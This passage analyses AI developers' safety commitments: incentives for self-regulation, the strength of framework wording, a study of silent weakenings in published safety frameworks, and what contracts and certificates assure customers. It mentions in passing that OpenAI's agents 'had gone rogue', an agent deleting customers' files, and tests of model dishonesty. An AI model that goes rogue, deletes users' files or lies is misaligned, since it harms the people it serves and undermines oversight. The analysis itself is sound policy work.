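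Companies also share a reputation, which weakens each one's incentive to protect it. Suppose a failure at any one of five equal-sized AI companies would cost the group $10 billion in lost business, spread evenly. A company that prevents its own failure saves itself only $2 billion. If prevention costs $3 billion, the company has no commercial reason to pay for it, although the industry would come out $7 billion ahead. Real losses aren't spread evenly, since the company at fault usually suffers most, but the others suffer too. In September 2026, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic warned in a post on X that AI could end humanity. The post got 142 million views, and Axios described panic across the AI labs.

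Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks the incentives are already strong enough. "Labs face significant liability if their models cause harm," he wrote on X that month, and he predicted that any lab that neglects alignment (getting models to do what people intend) will fall behind. Liability helps with the problem in the example because it makes the company that failed pay for the harm. But it works only where victims can trace the harm to a model and prove it in court, and no company can pay more than it owns. Competition has a similar limit, because a company is more likely to lose business over failures its customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, than over harm to people who aren't customers.

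Companies can also protect a shared reputation by holding one another to a common standard. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said in September 2026 that OpenAI was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs on "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Amodei also spoke of a dialogue with the rest of the industry about better standards and checks.

### Promises instead of laws

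Voluntary standards can protect the public, but they can also persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Altman's statements since 2023 show why people suspect the latter. In May 2023 he raised the possibility of licensing. By November he was describing how hard it was to tell people "Trust us" about a powerful and scary technology while asking governments to regulate it later (Mollman, 2023). In May 2025 he urged senators not to let regulation slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). According to a summary that thezvi quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he called proposals for mandatory vetting before release "disastrous". In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed regulation (Daily Sabah, *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026). On July 29, after OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he backed legislation to slow AI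 development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026).

Seven weeks later, on September 15, he defended self-regulation at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's customer conference. He said the world should trust AI companies because "we are going to do the right thing because it's the right thing". He accepted that people are right to be afraid. "We will get it right," he promised, and he said companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of their models' capabilities. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, said at the same conference that no new laws were needed and that companies should decide for themselves when to release a model.

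Altman says he expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony and it never did, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), so his changes of position don't prove that he is using promises to hold off laws. Without a law, a voluntary standard is better than nothing. But his appeal at Dreamforce depends on trusting the companies' motives, which outsiders can't inspect. That requires more faith than his 2023 proposal to have independent experts check OpenAI's work. The critics came from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to leaving such decisions to "a handful of the richest people in the world", and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, said that the public could not trust tech oligarchs to regulate themselves.

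Sacks accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite. He says Amodei spreads fear to get strict laws that only Anthropic can easily comply with, a strategy known as regulatory capture. So a company looks as if it is avoiding oversight if it opposes regulation and shutting out competitors if it supports it. The only way to tell whether either suspicion is right is to read the proposals. Amodei says Anthropic tries to favor rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies only to developers of the most powerful models, which counts against Sacks's accusation in that case. Kahn adds that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

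Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, shares the worry about big companies but wants rules. "AI needs guardrails," he wrote on September 13 in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, and the dispute is over who writes them. He called a handful of Silicon Valley companies a cartel and accused them of using fear to get around competition rules and set terms for everyone else. His main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, but it did not publish how another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

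Gomez wants companies to rely on evidence instead of authority. His essay calls for "evidenced standards", and Kervin (2026) reported on his appearance at the ALL IN conference that week under the headline *AI companies need to show their work*. This answers Altman directly, since people who can examine the evidence do not have to trust anyone's motives. The credit-rating precedent supports Gomez's view that the criteria should be public and that new evaluators should be able to qualify. It is also a warning about outside evaluators who depend on fees from the companies they assess.

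Gomez has interests too, since Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries, and competes with the companies he criticizes. In 2022, Cohere and two other developers wrote recommendations for the whole industry. But those recommendations were optional, and the three companies invited others to help revise them, which made the effort very different from a closed group with an exemption from competition law.

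### Commercial and moral reasons

A company can consider its effects on people because ignoring them would cost it money, or because those people matter regardless of the financial consequences. Companies tend to give both reasons, and both often justify the same conduct, such as preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, which is bad for patients and for sales.

The commercial and moral reasons for considering impacts lead to different conclusions when nobody notices the harm. In the hospital example, patients who phone may wait longer because the nurses are busy with messages that the chatbot marked urgent. A patient on hold can't trace the delay to a model, so neither the hospital nor the developer loses any trust. Only the moral reason gives them grounds to measure the delay. The same is true of harm to the workers who review models' outputs for a contractor, because they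 buy nothing from the developer and many of its customers don't know they exist.

If people near a planned data center fear something harmless, the company still has a commercial reason to spend heavily on reassuring them. Morally, it owes them an honest explanation, but the rest of the money would do more good if spent on a real problem that nobody is protesting.

Candor is the hardest case because people disagree about whether it is good for business. Gioino's airlines found it profitable to stop mentioning danger. Amodei thinks AI companies don't have to choose between candor and commercial advantage. "Honesty is the right thing on the merits," he wrote, and for public credibility it is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" distracting people from risks, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. His claim about credibility is a prediction,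 and it could be wrong even if his moral claim is right. Ma also noted that Amodei, who once warned that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, had recently called it a multiplier of output, and that Altman had softened his message too, while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The two men may have changed their minds about the evidence, but investors can't tell from the milder forecasts whether they did.

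Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can lose business by acting on the moral reason. Collins reports that Anthropic lost its contract after refusing to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI promptly replaced it, under an agreement that prohibits using OpenAI's technology to spy on Americans. Anthropic may have won some customers by refusing, so this doesn't prove its motives were purely moral. But most of the people such surveillance would have affected were never going to buy anything from Anthropic, while the Pentagon was already a paying customer.

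## What counts as a safety commitment, and how commitments are changed

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, outsiders could see what it had done. More often they have only a company's written promise about what it will do later, perhaps with a model that doesn't exist yet. Some of these promises would stop a profitable launch and others require almost nothing, sometimes because of a single verb in the wording.

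### Commitments, descriptions, forecasts and aspirations

A safety commitment is a statement that binds a company, strongly or weakly, to a safety practice. If the company doesn't follow the practice, it has broken its word. A description reports what the company does or has done, and is true or false when published. A forecast states what the company expects, so if things turn out differently, the company was wrong but broke no promise. An aspiration names a goal without promising to reach it.

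Real sentences often fall between these types. In *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers rewrite their safety frameworks, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute ranks verbs by how strongly they commit a company. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are the strongest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu counts all of these as commitments of some strength. A plain present-tense statement such as "we test every model" ranks with "must", because a policy that describes a practice implies that the company will keep it up. One developer in the study first wrote that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attacks by testers), but changed this in the next version of its framework to say that safety cases "may be updated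 if deemed necessary".

The strength of a promise depends only partly on its verb. A reader also needs to know who is bound, what they must do, under what condition, what follows from a bad result, and who may change the promise. A developer that promises to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons has promised little if it doesn't say what it will do when a model fails the test. If it promises not to release that model, it may still use it internally.

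Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, but does not need the trust's agreement. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the company can end a commitment on the same day it announces the change.

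Five sentences from current frameworks differ a good deal in strength:

| Company | Sentence | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" about improving the framework | Firm commitment to a small thing |
| Meta | "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that safeguards work | Conditional commitment |
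| xAI | "xAI applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk" | Description that implies a commitment |
| Anthropic | "We expect that we will also invest some time" in answering outside reviewers' questions | Forecast, or a very weak commitment |
| Anthropic | "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | Aspiration |

Microsoft's sentence has a firm verb and a deadline, but the discussion it requires can end without any change. Meta's is the strongest of the five because it could stop a launch if tests suggest that a model without safeguards has crossed Meta's high-risk threshold. But Meta itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and the sentence doesn't cover internal use.

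The xAI sentence replaced a requirement that the dishonesty rate be below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was generous, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met it. Nobody can check the new version because it doesn't specify its "criteria".

Anthropic's last sentence begins with "We will" but promises only to work toward outside review. The same section of the policy makes a firm commitment in one case, where Anthropic must complete an outside review if a risk report covers its "highly capable" models and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

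### Why some promises are believed

Outsiders can learn something about a company from a promise if a company that didn't care about safety would lose a lot by making it or breaking it. Suppose a hospital group thinks that half of all developers take safety seriously. If 90 percent of both the serious developers and the others promise to "put safety first", a developer that makes the promise still has a 50 percent chance of being serious. Now suppose that 90 percent of serious developers but only 20 percent of the others promise to let independent reviewers publish whatever they find. Out of 100 developers, 45 serious ones and 10 others make that promise, so a developer that makes it has a 45 in 55 chance of being serious, or about 82 percent.

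Several measures in Anthropic's policy discourage breaches. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. These measures help enforce the current policy but do much less to prevent the company from rewriting it.

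Anthropic has also accepted a costly training delay, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face hack. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

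Accounts of the announcement differ on what Anthropic halted. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delayed release and limits on employees' use of the model, and quoted Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in general release. These may be separate measures, since Amodei mentioned more than one model.

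Holding back a product and reassigning engineers both cost money, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as that weekend's rumors that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. If they were reacting to the delay, then the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is serious about safety, because a company that expects a pause to raise its share price could announce one without caring about safety.

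Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no incident had triggered it. That may be to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that customers could not have counted on the delay beforehand, as they are supposed to be able to when a company promises to pause.

### The right to revise

Companies have good reasons to keep the right to change their commitments. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. Anthropic also keeps a public record of where it fell short of the old policy, including one round of tests it finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

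Thresholds have caused more trouble than schedules. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A company that had promised to stop at a certain test score might therefore stop unnecessarily, or continue when it should have stopped.

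The other reason is competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful developer may lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as the main reason for the changes in version 3.0, though it adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

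The objection is that a promise to pause changes a company's behavior only when the company would rather continue, so a promise it can drop at that point gives no assurance. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider safety promises from any AI lab worthless. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". But a reader could reasonably have taken the earlier text as firm. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for the research institute GovAI, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

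The arguments for revision justify some changes better than others. A company that learns a test is unreliable has a good reason to replace the test, but not to remove the rule about what happens when a model fails. Competition is a better reason to loosen that rule, but it was foreseeable in 2023. A company that worries about rivals can say from the start that its promise depends on what they do, so that customers know what they are being promised.

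A company can also keep the right to revise its commitments while limiting how quickly changes take effect. It could promise six months' notice before weakening a commitment, or keep applying the old rules to any model already in training. Anthropic's rules for changing its policy include neither measure, though either would give customers, staff and regulators time to object.

Anthropic has moved many of its plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company grades its own progress and keeps old goals online. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty program do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the goal's original wording, and Anthropic reports that it finished on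 October 6, 2026. Goals like this are fairly useful because outsiders can compare the result with the original wording, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

### What happened to the promises to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards the company could not put in place immediately. Two executives could approve temporary measures.

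In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts the change as an undisclosed weakening. Anthropic has a partial defense, because the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the permanent ones. Version 2.2 also still included a firm promise that if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

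Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, both limited to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

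One promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic would then delay until its protections were at least as good as theirs.

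Neither promise covers the case where competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the case Anthropic worries about most and possibly the most likely one. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may also pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic accurately described this as a clarification of something already true. Any company is free to pause, so the sentence adds very little obligation.

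Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the policy's higher levels would be very hard for the company to meet alone. It had considered defining those levels loosely enough to meet easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. Openly dropping a promise is more honest than redefining it so that it requires little. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted the field to slow down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

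OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on competitors in April 2025. The second version of its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. To use the clause, OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework's changelog mentions the clause.

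Google DeepMind changed its framework in September 2025. Version 3.0 allows the company, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. It also made a threshold vaguer, although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 had defined one dangerous level of capability as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no number or dates.

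The rule in Meta's first framework for a model that reached the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". The second version, from April 2026, changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The changelog entry that Zhu quotes states this change plainly but gives no reason for it. One could defend the new rule by arguing that the public is exposed to the model only with its safeguards. But the new rule depends much more on Meta's ability to tell whether those safeguards will withstand attackers.

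Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard, have criticized such changes. If every developer may relax its commitments when a competitor does, a lapse at one company can also loosen the rules at several others. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the company that lapsed would slow this loosening but not prevent it.

### Counting the changes

Zhu tried to measure whether companies usually tell readers what they have changed, which individual examples can't show. Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit, along with each company's account of each revision. The collection contains 43 framework files, including some that a company replaced without a new version number, and nine related documents.

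Seven of the developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Each was retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added.

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength is not material. Removing an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", which commits the company to every item named, but not if it begins with "for example".

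Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
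- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer revises its framework and publishes a changelog with three lines: "Security audits are now yearly instead of every two years", "We created a safety committee" and "We updated our testing schedule". A reader who compares the two versions finds five material changes:

| Change | Direction | In the changelog? |
| --- | --- | --- |
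| Security audits every year, previously every two years | Strengthened | Announced |
| New safety committee | Added | Announced |
| Tests every twelve months, previously every six | Weakened | Partially announced |
| "Will share results with outside evaluators" becomes "may share" | Weakened | Silent |
| Promise to delay a model that fails its tests disappears | Removed | Silent |

The strict rate is (2 + 1) ÷ 5, or 60 percent, and the lenient rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. Four of the changes affect existing commitments, and three of those four (75 percent) weaken or remove one. The changelog is accurate, but its readers would probably think the framework had become stricter.

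The rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If the researcher counted the promise about outside evaluators as two promises, one about universities and one about governments, there would be six material changes, four of them not fully announced in the changelog. The strict rate would rise to 67 percent even though the company had done nothing different.

The eight real revisions that came with some account contained 392 material changes. Under the strict measure, 252 of these (64 percent) were unannounced or only partially announced. Under the lenient measure, the figure was 118 (30 percent).

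| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken or remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
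| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four revisions were xAI's. They contained 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves these revisions out of the rates because there was no account to compare with the text, so xAI, which told its readers least, does not appear in the ranking.

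Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, but the figure is still 70 percent without those cases. It excludes the 173 commitments that the companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. A weaker commitment also doesn't always mean less safety, because dropping a useless test counts as a weakening under this definition.

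In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The revised framework leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't list this change.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly the same, at 33 and 30 percent. So companies mentioned the area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory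 obligations".

Zhu does not infer that companies deliberately hide changes that weaken their commitments. The people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added. Either way, a customer who relies on the changelog gets an overly favorable impression of the changes.

### How far to trust the count

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, made the first pass at coding all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest, then later re-examined 249 whose codes differed from those produced in repeated runs of the model. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the changes independently. Every model used in the checks was a version of Claude, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study. A model from another developer would have been a useful comparison.

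The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

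The strict rate was fairly stable under these checks. On a sample of 50 commitments, Zhu's codes gave 58 percent and the two models' codes gave 52 and 55 percent. The lenient rate was much less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after the re-examination because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

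The gap between weakenings and strengthenings should also be treated with some caution. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those contain only two or four strengthenings. The statistical test treats all the changes as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably an author. Zhu acknowledges this problem when comparing types of changelog, and it applies here too. Without a comparison with other industries, nobody knows whether 64 percent is unusually high for a company's safety rules.

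The evidence is strongest for the modest conclusion that these accounts leave out some important changes. Longer accounts didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict measure, didn't mention 58 of 86 material changes. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The rates of unmentioned changes did not fall after SB 53 began requiring large developers to justify material changes.

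### Redlines

A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. In December, Anthropic (2026) still linked to them next to the corresponding versions.

Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 separately from the other twelve. The redline marked all five of its material changes. With only Anthropic's written summaries, two of the five would have been silent on the strict measure and one on the lenient measure. The test is small, and its result is partly true by definition, since a complete redline can't omit a change.

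Even with a redline, readers have to assess the changes themselves. This one marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, without identifying which of the others mattered. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change with its direction, so that a reader such as a hospital group's lawyer could check the list against the text in an afternoon.

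Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. The company rewrote the whole document, so a redline might have marked nearly every line and helped little. A list of dropped and weakened promises would have been more useful for this version than for any other.

Readers can compare versions themselves when the old text is still available. Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. But when Zhu collected the documents, the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, and left only a changelog. Meta replaced its first framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available, so two people quoting version 1.1 could disagree about which models it covered.

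## What customers are offered as assurance of model safety

A hospital group choosing a model needs to know what a developer has promised and what the group can do if a promise turns out to be false. Developers and other suppliers offer about seven kinds of assurance. The table lists them by how much they give a customer to act on, from least to most.

| Assurance | What the hospital group can do if things turn out badly |
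| --- | --- |
| Marketing language | Complain to a consumer-protection authority, or try to prove in court that the claim misled it |
| System card | The same, plus a contract claim if the contract covers published documentation |
| Trust portal | Bring a contract claim if the contract repeats the promise, or leave |
| Certificate | Complain to the body that issued it, which can withdraw it |
| Warranty in a contract | Claim its losses from the seller, usually up to a limit |
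| Indemnity | Have the seller defend certain lawsuits and pay the damages |
| Insurance | Claim from an insurer, up to the policy's limit |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses from certain claims. The hospital can use an indemnity or an insurance policy without proving that anyone made a false statement about the model.

### Marketing, system cards and trust portals

If a sales representative wrongly tells a hospital that a chatbot is safe for patients, the claim may break consumer-protection law, but the hospital will struggle to get money back under its contract. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses replaces all earlier "communications and understandings, whether written or oral". The order form, which lists what the customer is buying, takes priority over the rest of the agreement. A hospital that cares about a particular safety claim should therefore try to get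 it written into the order form.

A system card is more useful to the hospital because it contains test results. If a card reports how often a model gives harmful medical answers, the hospital can estimate how many nurses it needs to check the model's answers. But the tests did not cover this hospital's guidelines, and critics have accused developers of leaving out results they had promised governments.

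A customer might be able to enforce parts of a system card against OpenAI. In the May 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects". The agreement defines documentation as whatever OpenAI gives customers or makes public, which seems to include system cards. However, a card mostly describes how a model did in tests before release, and that description can be true even if the model later fails. OpenAI also declines to guarantee that outputs will be accurate. The customer would have a better case if the card described a safeguard that the service lacked, such as a filter for questions about suicide methods.

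Trust portals mostly cover security. OpenAI gives business customers its latest independent audit reports in confidence, on written request and at most once a year. It also promises to follow a published list of security measures. If it materially weakens them, a customer may end the contract by giving notice within five business days of the update. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer would have to check the list about once a week to be sure of not missing the deadline.

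### What the certificates examine

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's internal controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every examination covers security. The company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check that each promptly lost access to customers' data.

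ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To get a certificate, a company needs a policy on AI, people responsible for it, and procedures for assessing risks and effects on individuals and society. It must also monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks that the company has these procedures and follows them. The company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, and the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong answers.

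AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closest to examining behavior. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance, and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review policies and also test the agent itself, for instance by trying to make it invent facts, reveal private data or produce harmful content. The certificate applies to one product, so a developer's certificate for its own agent would not cover a chatbot that a hospital built on the same model.

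A hospital's chatbot could tell a patient to take two medicines that are dangerous together even if every control in its SOC 2 report worked. The software could have encrypted the patient's question, let only authorized staff read it, and logged the chatbot's answer. The developer could also have complied with ISO/IEC 42001. It could have identified dangerous medical advice as a risk, tested for it, decided that the remaining error rate was acceptable, and recorded who approved that decision. Neither auditor would have had to test the model's advice about the two medicines.

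These certificates still give the hospital some evidence about safety. A developer with no procedure for handling complaints will probably take longer to notice that its model gives dangerous answers. Poor security could let an attacker change the chatbot's instructions. But a certificate supports claims only about what the auditor examined, and a hospital should read the statement of scope to see which products and offices that included.

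Testing the product gives more direct evidence, but it also has limits. If an assessor asks 1,000 medical questions and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. (This approximate upper limit is three divided by the number of tests.) At that rate, a hospital that receives 200,000 messages a year would get about 600 dangerous answers. Even that estimate assumes that the assessor's questions resemble those patients ask and that the model doesn't change after the test.

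### What researchers found in the contracts

Contracts better show what a company will stand behind, because a false promise can cost it money. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 6, 2025. None of the six providers gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties, for both free and paid services. The providers promised 30 days' notice of new terms, but all kept the right to change the service itself without notice.

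The method was fairly careful. Two people read each provider's terms and answered a list of 59 questions. In 57 cases one reader found information that the other had not reported, and in 29 they reported different things, so a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle the answers. It is also relatively easy to check whether a contract contains a quality assurance. But Pandit and colleagues studied consumers in the European Union and left out business contracts, so their results apply to a patient who uses ChatGPT at home but not to the hospital group.

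*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they appeared online in February 2026. The providers generally gave users ownership of the generated code and made them responsible for whether it was correct, safe and legal. Cursor and Replit also required users to cover the companies' losses from certain legal claims, while OpenAI offered some business customers protection against claims over output, unless they had disabled or ignored its safety features.

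Treude describes these findings as preliminary and gives counts for few of them. The documents mix consumer terms, business terms and, for Amazon's tool, a 2023 service-level agreement, so they don't show what a large software company could negotiate. Treude's more useful observation is that these contracts treat an agent's actions as the user's own. That is reasonable if a programmer approves each change, but harder to defend if an agent makes 400 changes overnight. OpenAI has since applied the same rule to its personal agents, called "dots". Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for a dot's actions, including purchases, and for supervising it appropriately.

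The best-known figures on business contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack (2025), in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, and Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compare AI vendors with companies that sell other software online:

| Contract term | AI vendors | Other online software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
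| Vendor commits to obeying all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor covers intellectual-property claims against the customer | 33% | 58% |
| Vendor limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor claims broad rights to use the customer's data | 92% | 63% |

According to these figures, AI vendors promise less than other software companies on almost everything, though most of those companies don't warrant their documentation either. Liability caps are common in both groups, so a cap alone isn't evidence that an AI company distrusts its product.

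The sample is a serious weakness. Mack describes it as "a sampling of contracts" without giving its size, the vendors' names or the selection method. The percentages for AI vendors would fit a sample as small as 24 contracts, with 4, 4, 8, 21 and 22 of them containing the terms in the table, but they would also fit many larger samples. If the sample were 24 randomly chosen contracts, the true share of vendors that warrant their documentation could be anywhere from about 7 to 36 percent. The gap with other software would probably be real, but its size would be uncertain.

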